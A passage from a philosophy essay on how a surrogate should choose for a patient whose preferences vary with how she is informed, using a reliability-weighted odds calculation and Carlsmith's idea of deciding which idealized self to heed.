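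The disagreement then becomes a question about reliability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that patients like Ana choose what is in fact better for them 70 per cent of the time after the leaflet, 80 per cent of the time after a consultation and 55 per cent of the time after talking to a friend. Suppose also that these figures hold whether or not the tablet is better for them, and that their errors on the different routes are independent. If we start with even odds that the tablet is better for Ana, her three responses change the odds to

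(30/70) × (80/20) × (55/45) ≈ 2.1,

which is a probability of about 68 per cent. Her brother should accept for her.

This calculation does not use the 60, 30 and 10 per cent chances or the position of the leaflet. It gives weight to a route for its reliability, however likely she was to take it. This improves on the closest-route rule and on weighting by chance. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because all three responses come from the same woman with the same fears.

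The reliability figures would also be hard to find. We could follow patients for ten years and see how those informed in each way got on, but we would need a way to tell who had chosen well. If we asked whether they were glad of their choice, patients who had trusted a doctor might be gladder because of that trust, whether or not they had chosen well. Fumagalli reports that even Hausman acknowledges that people often fail to meet the conditions under which preferences are good evidence.

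Nearly every theory of well-being agrees that a painful illness is bad for a person, so if patients who read the leaflet often ended up in avoidable pain because they had misjudged the benefit, we would have evidence against the leaflet. But Ana's two responses may differ only over how much one small risk matters relative to another. If the right trade-off for her is independent of what she would prefer, one route may be better at revealing it. If the right trade-off is simply the one she makes, there is no separate fact for either response to be evidence of, and the evidential view doesn't resolve the disagreement.

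### Deciding which self to heed

In that case Ana may have to make the trade-off herself. Carlsmith comes to a similar conclusion about values in general. A person can be wrong about how to achieve what she already values. But once she has corrected those errors, what she would value under various conditions is just another set of facts, and she has to decide how to respond to them. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The friend seemed to think he would have to accept that self's values as his own, but Carlsmith answers that he could refuse.

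On this view, Ana's possible selves are advisers. She might learn that reading the leaflet would make her cautious and talking to her doctor would make her bold, and then decide she wants to be cautious about her health. Her decision is part of what makes the cautious answer hers. This differs from using her present attitudes to discover which route was proper all along, since there may have been no proper route before she decided.

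One worry is that such a decision must be arbitrary, like picking one of two identical tins from a shelf. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply, but notes that someone picking a tin is indifferent between the tins, whereas people making these decisions usually care a great deal. Ana could also give reasons for her decision, such as having watched her mother take too many medicines. Those reasons might not have persuaded every possible Ana, but she has them now.

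A decision of this kind can also be a mistake by her own standards. If she decides to be cautious because she believes the side effect is common, when it is in fact rare, she has reason to reconsider. So information still matters to her, even if no amount of it can settle the decision.

If Ana is awake, her brother can tell her how she would respond to each route and let her decide which response to trust. If she is unconscious, he can use anything she decided earlier, such as a remark that she always wants to go by what her doctor tells her. But if she never decided this, he can't find her decision by imagining the leaflet or the consultation more carefully. He will have to make the trade-off himself, and he should tell the doctor that he made it.
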